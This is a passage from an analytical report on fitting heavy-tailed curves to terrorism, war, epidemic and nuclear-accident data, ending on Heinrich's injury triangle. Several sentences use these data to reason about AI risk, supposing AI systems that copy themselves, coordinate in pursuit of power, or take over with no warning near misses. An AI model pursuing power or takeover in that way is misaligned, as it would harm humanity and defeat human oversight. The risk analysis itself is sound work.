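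Leaving out September 11 also affects the two analyses very differently. Restoring it to the 994 attacks in the simple power-law calculation would change the sum of logarithms that determines the tail index by less than 1%. In the other analysis, the fitted curve implies that the 33 attacks above 100 deaths exceed that threshold by about 95 deaths on average, and restoring September 11 would raise the average to roughly 170. If September 11 belongs to the same distribution, removing it from such a small sample makes the distribution's tail look much lighter than it is.

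### One global process or many local ones

The calculation treats each attack's death toll as an independent draw from a single distribution that applies worldwide and doesn't change over 40 years. Gill (2013) objects that terrorism changed greatly over that period. For instance, home-grown terrorism declined in Western Europe, while Chechen attacks became regular after the Soviet Union collapsed. He thinks the two clusters of thresholds in the resamples may reflect two or more eras. Clauset and Woodard instead suspect that the slight curvature behind those clusters comes from pooling different types of local events.

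Attacks also cluster in time, as earthquakes do. Schoenberg notes that death tolls could follow a power law whether or not attacks are independent, so the good fit isn't evidence that they are. Clauset and Woodard reply that their method doesn't require independence and that a more detailed model could include the correlations. Clustering matters more for a forecast, which has to predict the number of attacks, than for their estimate about the past, which takes that number as given. White illustrates the difficulty of forecasting with American presidents. In 1864 none had been assassinated, so a forecast from past data would have been zero, but assassins killed three of the ten who served between 1865 and 1901. Someone extrapolating from that period would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, and there was one.

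Pooling also raises a question about physical limits. Mohler calculates that, with a tail index of 1.4, there is a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills about 37,000 people or more, which seems implausible for attackers with knives. When Clauset and Woodard fit each type of weapon separately, the estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 rose to 56%. Explosives contributed most, at 37%, and knives only about 1%. The estimate for "other or unknown" weapons, the category that includes September 11, was about 6%, with a lower bound of zero.

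Some later evidence suggests that the global curve is not merely a result of combining data from different countries. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports that death tolls from attacks between 2002 and 2014 follow a power law within individual cities, although it shows fitted exponents for only two. Clauset and Woodard call the regularity a puzzle because individual attacks depend so heavily on local circumstances.

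An attack's death toll depends on what counts as a single attack. The Global Terrorism Database attributes 1,385 deaths to the plane that hit the World Trade Center's south tower, according to the Washington Institute. If that crash counts as a separate attack, the simple calculation gives a 63% chance of at least one attack that deadly. But two of the deadliest attacks ever recorded would then have happened on the same morning, which is hardly compatible with independent draws. Deaths may also be a poor measure of what terrorists are trying to achieve. Gill observes that in May 2013 the murder of one soldier in London drew far more attention in Western countries than a series of attacks in Iraq that killed 449 people.

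### How the forecasts fared

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021, this time with September 11 in the data. They estimated a 19% to 46% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11, depending on the tail model, if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. The chance was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000.

No attack on the scale of September 11 occurred during the decade, although terrorism was frequent. Miller's *Overview* (2015) counts more than 16,800 attacks in 2014, and the University of Maryland (2020) reported nearly 8,500 in 2019. These totals come from the broader database and include attacks that killed nobody, so they don't match any scenario exactly, but the decade was probably closer to 2,000 deadly attacks a year than to 400. In the 2,000-attack scenario, the probability of no attack on that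 scale was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so the outcome favours the lognormal by a factor of only 1.5.

Attacks somewhat smaller than September 11 are more informative. In June 2014 the Islamic State killed 670 prisoners at Badush prison in Iraq, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Both death tolls fall between the 500 at Sinjar and the 2,749 in New York, a range that was empty in the original data. They are also evidence against the lightest tail in the discussion, the best-fitting curve that Reich and Porter obtained above 100 deaths. On that curve, an attack that kills at least 100 people has about a one-in-a-million chance of killing at least 1,200, compared with about 1 in 32 under a power law with a tail index of 1.4.

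How these attacks rank depends on what counts as terrorism. CSIS's *Hamas's October 7 Attack* ranks the October 7 attack as the third deadliest since 1970, leaving out massacres that were part of ethnic cleansing, such as those in Rwanda in 1994. Vision of Humanity calls it the deadliest since September 11.

Clauset and three colleagues tried the method on a war in progress. In *Forecasting the Risk of Extreme Massacres in Syria* (Scharpf, Schneider and colleagues, 2014), they used the number of civilians killed per day in each Syrian province up to the end of February 2013. The highest count in that period was 360. They estimated a 2.6% to 5.2% chance of at least 500 deaths in one province on a single day during the next three months if the violence continued at the same level. On 21 April, their source recorded 503 deaths in the province around Damascus.

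Scharpf and colleagues count this as a success, because they consider any chance above 1% a reason for alarm. But they had also called such a massacre relatively unlikely, and one case cannot show whether events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Even if the probabilities are accurate, at least 19 out of 20 alarms at that level would be false.

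## Wars, epidemics and other mass deaths: extending a curve towards extinction

The September 11 attacks killed about one in every two million people alive at the time. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, and some earlier wars and epidemics killed a larger share. These wars and epidemics are the closest recorded events to human extinction. Several researchers have fitted curves to records of such events, and some have extended the curves far beyond the largest death tolls in the data.

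### Catastrophes since 1500

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divides each death toll by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. Steinhardt puts the rate at about 0.002 a year for events that kill at least 10%. These rates imply a tail index of about 1, but the estimate is rough, since 0.002 a year is only one event in five centuries.

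If the same line extended to smaller disasters, those killing at least 0.1% of humanity would occur 0.2 times a year, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08 a year. Historians may have missed many of the smaller disasters. Steinhardt also suggests that the true curve may be lognormal, which would make the largest events rarer than the line predicts.

Steinhardt does not extend the line to extinction. If it continued that far, an event that kills everyone would happen once in 5,000 years (a rate of 0.0002 a year). Our species is about 300,000 years old, so at that rate it should have died out long ago. People lived in small, scattered groups for most of that time, so the modern rate may not apply to them. But the fossil record also suggests that the line overestimates the rate of extinction. Steinhardt cites an average of about one extinction per species per million years, which is 200 times lower.

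Steinhardt also estimates the risk from AI separately from the curve. The historical rate implies about a 5% chance that some event will kill at least 10% of humanity within 25 years, and Steinhardt adds another 10% for AI because it shares features with past causes of catastrophe. AI can copy itself, as pathogens do, and AI systems might coordinate in pursuit of power, as armies do. On this view, the causes of past disasters help in estimating the risk from AI, whatever the slope of the curve.

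### How wars become large

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), using battle deaths in the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths fit a power law with a tail index of 0.53 ± 0.07. Below that threshold the curve bends, so different processes may produce the smaller wars. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

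Futurism reported that Clauset also used the model to estimate the wait until humanity's "doomsday", with a median of 1,339 years and a range from 383 to 11,489. The fitted curve gives roughly the same wait for a war with a billion battle deaths. Such a war would kill about an eighth of today's population, before counting civilians, so this "doomsday" would fall well short of extinction.

With a tail this heavy, it is hard to tell whether the risk of large wars has changed. Ten large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changes, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The calm would have to last about another century to show that the risk had fallen.

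Large wars seem to grow out of the same process as smaller ones. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares the battle deaths in each year of a conflict with those in the year before, using data from 1946 to 2008. With each additional year, the annual toll had about a 10% chance of doubling and about a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. The researchers then simulated civil wars by drawing a duration and a first-year toll from the record and multiplying the toll by a randomly drawn factor each year. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real ones. Without escalation, the simulation produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. Escalation therefore fills in the middle of the curve for wars, the range that would be nearly empty for AI if the gap hypothesis is right.

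Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they kill more than about 500 people a year, which thins the tail of their size distribution. Wars between states showed no such tendency, but the evidence is limited to 97 yearly changes in 18 wars. Matching the sizes of the interstate wars required multiplying the starting tolls by 20 and applying two escalation factors a year.

If this account is right, large wars are small wars that kept growing, and any small war could become a large one. But the same process can't continue up to extinction, because a war has less room to grow as it kills more of humanity. Its death toll could still increase tenfold after reaching 1% of the population, but can at most double after reaching half.

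### Heavy tails in wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and less reliable record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and killings by dictatorships. They counted civilians, so their figure for the Second World War is 73 million deaths, compared with 16.6 million in Clauset's data. They estimated a tail index of about 0.67 from the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths.

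Cirillo and Taleb also rescaled each toll to the population of 2015. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, which killed an estimated 13 million people, then counts as about 390 million deaths. Clauset objects to such rescaling because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The rescaling makes little difference to the tail index, which falls only to 0.63. Cirillo and Taleb also note that the rebellion's true toll could be ten times smaller, but removing or altering conflicts at random rarely changed their conclusion that the index is below 1.

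There is less data on epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least 1,000 people each. They fitted the tail to the 25 with more than about 200,000 deaths and obtained an index of about 0.62. One standard error either way gives a range of 0.47 to 0.91.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured intensity instead, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world population. They studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls, and left out those that treatments or vaccines had ended. The tail index was 0.71. Letting the number of epidemics per year vary over time, they estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years. The 95% interval of 332 to 489 years accounts for errors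 in the recorded tolls and durations, but not for uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

| Record | Events in the fitted tail | Measure | Tail index | An event ten times larger is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars (Clauset) | 51 | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 331 | All recorded deaths | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25 | Deaths | 0.62 | 4.2 |
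| Epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | 151 | Share of humanity killed per year | 0.71 | 5.1 |

All four indices are below 1, so the fitted power laws have infinite means. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal fits them as well as a power law. The fitted index also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. The index fitted to artificial lognormal data rose in the same way. The record also has large gaps. It contains only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485, and Corral lists ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that it omits.

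In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral showed how much its expected final death toll depended on the choice of curve. Past epidemics that reached a million deaths had killed 21 million people on average. The fitted lognormal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and the power law gave an infinite one.

A simple model of contagion also gives a reason to expect a power law. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average and a fixed share of the infected die. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and their sizes have a thin tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out by chance or spreads until it runs out of people to infect, so outbreak sizes fall into two separate groups. Outbreaks of every size occur only when R is 1, with a tail index of 0.5. Corral suggests that real epidemics may end up near that point because people react to a large outbreak and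 push R down. If so, the curve is continuous partly because people respond, and a disease that spread too fast for any response could leave a gap in it.

### What happens near the upper bound

No event can kill more people than there are, so an unbounded power law must fail somewhere before the top. Cirillo and Taleb handle this with a change of variable. Let Y be the number of deaths, L the lower threshold and H the world population. They replace each Y with

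Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

When Y is far below H, the formula barely changes it. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become 73.4 million, 3.6 billion deaths (half the population) become about 5 billion, and the deaths of 99% of the population become about 33 billion. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit, so Z can follow an unbounded heavy-tailed curve. Cirillo and Taleb fit that curve to the Z values and convert it back to deaths, which gives a finite mean.

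With deaths rescaled to the 2015 population, conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people had a capped mean of 36.9 million deaths and a plain average of 17.7 million. Epidemics above their own threshold had a capped mean of 20.1 million and a plain average of 13.9 million. The capped means are higher because they allow for events that the record is too short to contain. The deadliest conflict in the data, by share of population, killed 19% of humanity. On the fitted war curve, over half of the mean comes from conflicts deadlier than that.

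Raising the cap from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the mean for wars only to 40.4 million. But Corral points out that the result also depends on how the curve falls as it approaches the cap, and that researchers can't simply assume the form of that fall. The war estimates imply that a war that kills half of humanity has about a 30% chance of killing at least 99%, and that one that kills 99% has about a 65% chance of killing at least 99.99%. The probability of killing everyone is exactly zero, because it corresponds to an infinite Z. These numbers rest on the formula's assumptions, since two thousand years of records contain no evidence for or against any of them.

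Marani and colleagues avoid the cap by measuring deaths per year, which have no fixed maximum because an epidemic can be arbitrarily short. Their formula still extends to events unlike any in the data. In a conference abstract, they estimate that a pandemic that kills most of humanity occurs on average once in less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. Such a pandemic would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. According to Steinhardt, one reason to expect the curve to bend before that point is that a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts has nobody left to infect. However, pathogens are more dangerous to a species if they can also live in another one.

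### When the choice of model decides the answer

Vasco Grilo (2024) tested how much estimates of extinction risk depend on the type of curve fitted. Grilo used annual deaths in armed conflicts from 1400 to 2000, as a share of the world population. The database is incomplete for earlier centuries, so Grilo adjusted the figures using its compiler's guesses that it included 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400 and nearly all by 1900. Even after this adjustment, conflict deaths did not reach 1% of the world population in any year.

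Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to conflict deaths in the deadliest tenth of 601 years and used each to estimate the annual chance that conflict kills everyone. The median estimate was zero, either because the curve had a maximum below 100% of the population or because the probability was too small for the software to represent. The average was 0.59%, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. Grilo rejects the 5% figure because humanity's chance of surviving all 601 years would then be about 1 in 28 trillion.

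Even the power-law fits gave widely different answers. A power law fitted to the deadliest half of the years implied an annual extinction risk of about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,300. When Grilo used only the 32 deadliest years, the estimate fell to 1 in 110 billion. Grilo prefers the second estimate because the far tail is more relevant to extinction, but 32 years is a small sample for estimating a slope.

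The researcher Stephen Clare had earlier used a power law to estimate an annual risk of extinction from war of about 0.012%. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clare replied to a similar analysis by Grilo. Clare conceded that the 0.012% estimate was too high and should have given weight to other models, but thought that Grilo had overcorrected and that a result as small as Grilo's was a sign that something had gone wrong. Clare also questioned the use of deaths per year instead of deaths per war, because it splits a long war into several smaller events.

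Uncertainty about the model matters more here than anything in the data. If someone is 99% sure of the estimate of 1 in 110 billion and gives Clare's old estimate the remaining 1%, the combined annual risk is about 1 in 800,000, nearly 140,000 times the favoured estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the model they consider very unlikely, so it rises or falls in proportion to the weight they give that model.

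### Records kept by survivors

Grilo's argument from survival has a problem called observation selection, which arises when the event under study determines whether anyone is there to record it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, about 370 would still have inhabitants after 1,000 years. Historians on those planets would find no extinction in their records, and neither would historians on perfectly safe planets. A record with no extinctions is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a record with no large wars. Survival may still be some evidence of safety, since a safe planet is more likely to have historians at all, but people disagree about how to reason from their own existence.

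Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to record them. Grilo adds that humanity has not come close to extinction since 1400. A smooth curve with a 5% annual chance of killing everyone would normally also predict years in which war killed 10% or 50% of humanity, and the record contains none. Selection also has little effect on Steinhardt's rates, since an event that kills 1% or 10% of people leaves many survivors to record it. Selection matters more for the deadliest events. If half of the disasters that kill 95% of people went on to kill everyone, survivors would find only half of those disasters in their history.

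This check works only for dangers that also produce partial disasters. If a danger either did little harm or killed everyone, as an AI takeover would under the gap hypothesis, survivors would find no near misses, however high the risk had been.

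## Accidents at nuclear power plants: extreme events larger than the curve predicts

The nuclear industry has recorded hundreds of accidents and near misses, and three disasters that severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Nuclear power is the best-documented technology whose largest accidents may be dragon-kings, extreme events that arise from an extra mechanism. The evidence is stronger for the radiation released than for the money lost, but in both cases it depends on very few events.

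### What 174 accidents cost

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used news reports, official filings and published studies to compile a list of 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. They included accidents anywhere in the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to power plants, that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. Only 72 had a score on the official severity scale and only 33 had an estimate of the radiation released, so they measured severity in 2013 dollars. They added up the costs of destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death, which is at the low end of the values that US agencies use.

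Small accidents often go unreported, which makes the tail look too heavy. The researchers therefore fitted the curve only to accidents that cost at least $20 million (44 from before 1980 and 59 from after).

Fukushima cost $166 billion, about 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. That alone does not make it a dragon-king, because when the tail index α is below 1, the largest event typically accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total, or 45% at α = 0.55. Fukushima also cost 5.2 times as much as Chernobyl ($32 billion), but with the same α, the largest event is at least 5.2 times the second largest about 40% of the time.

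### After Three Mile Island

The industry responded to Three Mile Island with control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and risk models for individual plants. Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution of damage changed at about the same time. The median cost of accidents above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail grew heavier. The exceedance curve fell exponentially for the earlier accidents and fit a power law with an index of about 0.55 for the later ones. If both groups came from the same distribution, chance would produce a difference this large only 1.5% of the time.

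The evidence that typical damage fell is stronger than the evidence that the tail became heavier. Up to about $6 billion, early accidents were more likely than later ones to exceed any given size, and 11 of the 15 most expensive accidents happened before 1980. The later curve is higher only at the far end, where it depends on the three accidents that cost more than $10 billion. If the dates of the 103 accidents were shuffled at random, all three would fall after 1980 about 18% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that part of the fall in the median may come from better reporting of small accidents.

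An earlier analysis of a smaller set of 99 accidents did not find this change (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*). It found a tail index of about 0.7. Accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the shape of the curve did not change significantly after either disaster.

### What a quieter record implies

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the change after 1980 may reflect a wider pattern in which better safety and control suppress small events but allow more or larger extreme ones. However, a tail can also grow heavier without any increase in disasters. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents per decade, one of them a disaster, and a reform prevents 90 of the small ones. Disasters are as frequent as before, but they now make up one accident in ten instead of one in a hundred. An analyst who still used the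 old curve would see a tenth as many accidents and wrongly conclude that disasters had become ten times rarer.

A drop in small accidents is therefore reassuring only if the measures that prevented them also prevent large ones. Similarly, if AI developers trained away common minor failures without affecting the causes of rare serious ones, a fall in incidents would not mean that serious failures had become less likely.

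The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million has fallen from about 0.016 per reactor per year in 1970 to between 0.002 and 0.003, or roughly one accident a year worldwide. Even at this lower rate, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, gives 60 to 150 years.

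### Radiation releases that run away

For radiation, the researchers used the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which has no upper limit. An accident's magnitude is

M = log₁₀(20R),

where R is the radioactivity released, in terabecquerels. Each whole step means a tenfold larger release. Between magnitudes 2 and 5, accidents become steadily rarer, as they would under a power law. Four accidents then stand apart, with magnitudes between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. There is almost nothing between 5 and 7, a hundredfold range of releases. Wheatley and colleagues propose that above some threshold a cascade, in which each failure can cause others, makes the release uncontrollable.

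The gap hypothesis predicts this shape for AI, but the shape largely disappears when the researchers measure severity in dollars. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym cost $2.8 billion and $2.4 billion, less than several accidents with far smaller releases. Much of the damage depends on what is near the plant.

Three Mile Island's place in the group is also questionable. Its magnitude corresponds to a release about 2.5 times as large as Fukushima's, but Sornette and colleagues had left it out of their count of large releases because they considered the amount of radioactive gas and iodine released small.

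### How the outlier tests work

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares several tests for dragon-kings. The logarithms of power-law data follow an exponential distribution, so the tests measure how often an exponential would produce top values as extreme as the observed ones.

One test ranks the accidents by cost and compares the gaps between neighbours. Each gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two costs, multiplied by 1 for the first and second accidents, by 2 for the second and third, and so on. Under a power law, these weighted gaps all have the same expected value, 1/α. The four costliest accidents after 1980 were Fukushima, Chernobyl, Tsuruga in Japan ($15.5 billion) and Athens, Alabama ($2.1 billion). The three weighted gaps between them are 1.6, 1.5 and 6.0, which average 3.0, while those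 for the smaller accidents average about 1.6. A pure power law would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence for dragon-kings, and most of it comes from the gap between Tsuruga and Athens.

The gap test works badly for the four large radiation releases, because outliers of similar size have small gaps between them. Three other methods are available:

- The inward test starts with the largest value. If that value is an outlier, the analyst removes it and tests the next one. The other outliers can hide the largest by making it look less unusual, a problem called masking.
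- The outward test first sets aside all the suspected outliers except the smallest, and tests that one. This reduces masking, but because the analyst may run several tests, each has to meet a stricter standard.
- The mixture method fits an exponential plus a separate bell-shaped cluster, and checks whether the combination describes the data much better than the exponential alone.

The table shows the results for radiation. A low p-value is evidence of outliers.

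| Method | 15 largest releases | 20 largest releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gap test | p = 0.13 | p = 0.33 |
| Inward test | No outliers (p = 0.48) | No outliers (p = 0.84) |
| Outward test | Four outliers (p = 0.015) | No outliers (p = 0.67) |
| Mixture | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |

Wheatley and Sornette have good reasons to rely on the mixture method with 15 releases. The curve for 20 releases bends, and the mixture method is much better at finding clusters. In simulated samples of 15 values with a cluster of three outliers, it detected the cluster 93% of the time, compared with 4% for the inward test. But choosing a method after seeing a cluster makes it more likely that the method will find one. The mixture method also gave false alarms in 16% of samples without outliers, instead of the intended 10%.

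Outlier tests give more false alarms when the rest of the data do not follow the assumed curve. Wheatley and Sornette generated samples of 30 values, with no outliers, from a distribution with a heavier tail than the exponential. At one setting, a check meant to detect a wrong choice of distribution missed the problem half the time, and the outlier tests then gave false alarms in 30% to 50% of cases.

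The slope of the radiation curve is uncertain too. The fit to the 15 largest releases implies that about 1.2 of them should have a magnitude of 7 or more, but four did. If the slope were one standard error shallower, the expected number would be 3.4. Four such accidents would then be unsurprising, though their clustering would still be odd.

Even with more data, the answer can depend on which events the analyst uses to fit the curve. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, describe a test that Janczura and Weron applied to insurance claims from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. When they fitted a power law to all the claims, the two largest were outliers, but fitting only the upper tail left no outliers. Sornette and Ouillon interpret similar results for stock-market losses as evidence of a second mechanism, but a curve that bends gradually could also produce them.

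*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (2022), a later study with a much larger database, again found a power law with a separate group of runaway events at the top. It measured the severity of precursors, which are smaller events that share causes with a larger one and so provide evidence about it.

### Revised costs

The cost estimates changed in later work. According to the University of Sussex, the published version of the 2015 analysis put the combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at $425 billion, five times the cost of all the other accidents together. A list from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear still puts Fukushima at $166 billion but ranks it second. The estimate for Chernobyl must therefore have risen from $32 billion to about $259 billion, which reduces Fukushima's share of all damage from 60% to about a third.

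Wheatley and Sornette, two of the 2015 researchers, then built a new database of about 900 events with other colleagues, and the group called it much better than the old one. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) included the cost of replacing lost electricity and of modifying other plants.

| Accident | 2015 estimate | 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |
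| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $2.8 billion | $110–225 billion |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | Not among the 15 costliest | $32–54 billion |

Most of the new total for Three Mile Island is $100–200 billion for safety improvements at other plants. The researchers note that one could exclude this cost because the improvements were beneficial. An accident's measured severity can therefore depend more on how society responds than on the direct harm. The three disasters account for about 80% of all costs in the new database, so a few events still dominate. The $15.5 billion loss at Tsuruga, one of the three apparent outliers in the gap test, does not appear in the new cost breakdown.

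### Counting accidents and modelling them

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a nuclear accident through probabilistic safety assessment rather than by counting past disasters. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or an earthquake, and trace what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They estimate how likely each failure is and add up the probabilities of the sequences that end in core damage. The assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events and millions of sequences, and its documentation runs to over 10,000 pages.

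Such assessments typically put the chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors have had five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, counting three reactors at Fukushima separately, which is a rate of about 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year. The 95% interval for that rate is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the record is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic assessments but does not clearly contradict the most cautious ones.

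For financial losses the disagreement is larger. Sornette and colleagues compared the accident record with an engineering curve from the 1970s and concluded that engineers had underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar losses about 100-fold. They explain the difference with a simple cascade. An accident continues to the next stage with probability β, and each stage multiplies the additional damage by Λ. The losses then follow a power law with the index

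α = |ln β| / ln Λ.

The engineering curve corresponds to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which give an index of about 2.2. The accident record corresponds to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which give an index of about 0.54. An accident ten times larger is about 145 times rarer on the engineering curve but only 3.5 times rarer in the accident record. Small errors in estimating how failures spread can therefore cause large errors in the predicted frequency of the largest accidents, even if those accidents have no separate mechanism.

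Engineers object that their assessments apply to particular plants and often leave out external hazards, so comparing them with the worldwide accident record is unfair. Reactors also change after each accident, so old accidents may be a poor guide to current plants. Rose and Sweeting (2016) nevertheless found little or no sign of learning in the record of core-melt accidents, though with so few accidents, even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

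In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) avoided this shortage by using near misses. For each near miss, engineers estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the total reactor-years of operation gives an accident rate. For example, ten near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1% chance of core damage, would imply a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

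By this method, the risk of core damage at American plants fell about 100-fold after Three Mile Island and now roughly matches the engineering estimates. This is evidence that the reforms reduced the risk of disasters as well as small accidents, contrary to what the heavier tail might suggest. However, the method uses the engineering models to judge how close each near miss came to disaster, so the two are not independent. Those models missed 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

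The method is particularly weak on external hazards. For Japan, South Korea and India together, it gives a rate of about 1.4 in 10,000 per year if the 2011 tsunami is excluded, and nearly ten times that if it is included.

### A severity scale that stops at 7

The International Atomic Energy Agency rates nuclear events from 0 to 7, and each step is meant to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. When Wheatley and colleagues compared the ratings with damage in dollars, each step corresponded to only a 2.7-fold increase, and Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6 to fit the trend. Like some severity scores for AI errors, the scale has a maximum, so it can't be used to identify a dragon-king, an extreme event larger than the curve predicts.

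The scale also understates near misses, which can score at most 3 if they do no harm. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues point out that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level-7 disaster would score 6 if it were rated by risk. The events that provide the most information about disasters can therefore have low scores.

All three disasters had such forerunners. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later. In 1975 a reactor at Leningrad, of the same type as those at Chernobyl, lost coolant in a fuel channel and released radiation for a month. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and cut off part of its power supply, a warning of what the tsunami would do at Fukushima. These events showed how a serious accident could begin, but their modest damage gave little indication of what the same failures could cause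 elsewhere.

Counts of minor events are less informative. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) compared minor and serious events in six databases and found that they were correlated, but more weakly and less consistently than might be expected.

The 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors about 10 kilometres south of the one that melted down. A single external power line survived there, which let the operators keep control and prevent core damage. The official score for each of the four reactors was 3.

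## Injuries at work: whether minor accidents predict deaths

Nuclear disasters are so rare that it is hard to tell whether minor events give warning of them. Injuries at work are far more common. In 2015, private employers in the United States recorded 902,160 cases in which someone missed at least a day of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many safety managers have used such records, believing that preventing minor accidents also prevents deaths.

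That belief combines two claims. The first, about the shape of the severity curve, is that minor accidents outnumber serious ones. The second is that both have the same causes, so a company can prevent deaths by preventing cuts and sprains. The first can be true even if the second is false, but safety guidance often treats them as one claim. For example, IET's *The cost to industry of accidents and ill health* gives a typical ratio of about ten minor injuries and several hundred accidents without injury for every absence of more than three days. It then calls each near miss a "free lesson", because the same cause could have led to something much worse.

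### Heinrich's triangle

Both claims go back to Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compares the four editions of Heinrich's book. The first states, "The total of 330 accidents all have the same cause." The second drops that sentence and limits the ratio to similar accidents, and the third limits it further, to accidents of the same kind involving the same person. The numbers never changed, and Heinrich did not explain the new wording.

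Nobody can check the ratio, because the original files no longer exist. The number of cases behind it is also unclear. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases for the book, but Manuele links those cases to a different claim, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. The book's fourth edition attributes the ratio to a study of more than 5,000 cases. At least 4,500 of these would have had to be accidents without injury, which companies rarely recorded.

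The records of the time were also a poor guide to causes. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929), Heinrich complained that insurers' "cause" codes only named the machine involved. If a worker removed a guard from a lathe and was hurt, the insurer would record the lathe as the cause.

Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as major, and most of those were not even fractures. His ratio therefore can't be used to estimate how often people die, although many people who cite it take the single major injury to be a death or a maiming.

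In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch (2019) argues that some modern critics attribute claims to Heinrich that his texts do not support. But Heinrich did make the claim about shared causes. Manuele quotes him as saying that accidents without injury and major injuries have, on average, the same predominant causes.

### Ratios that depend on the work

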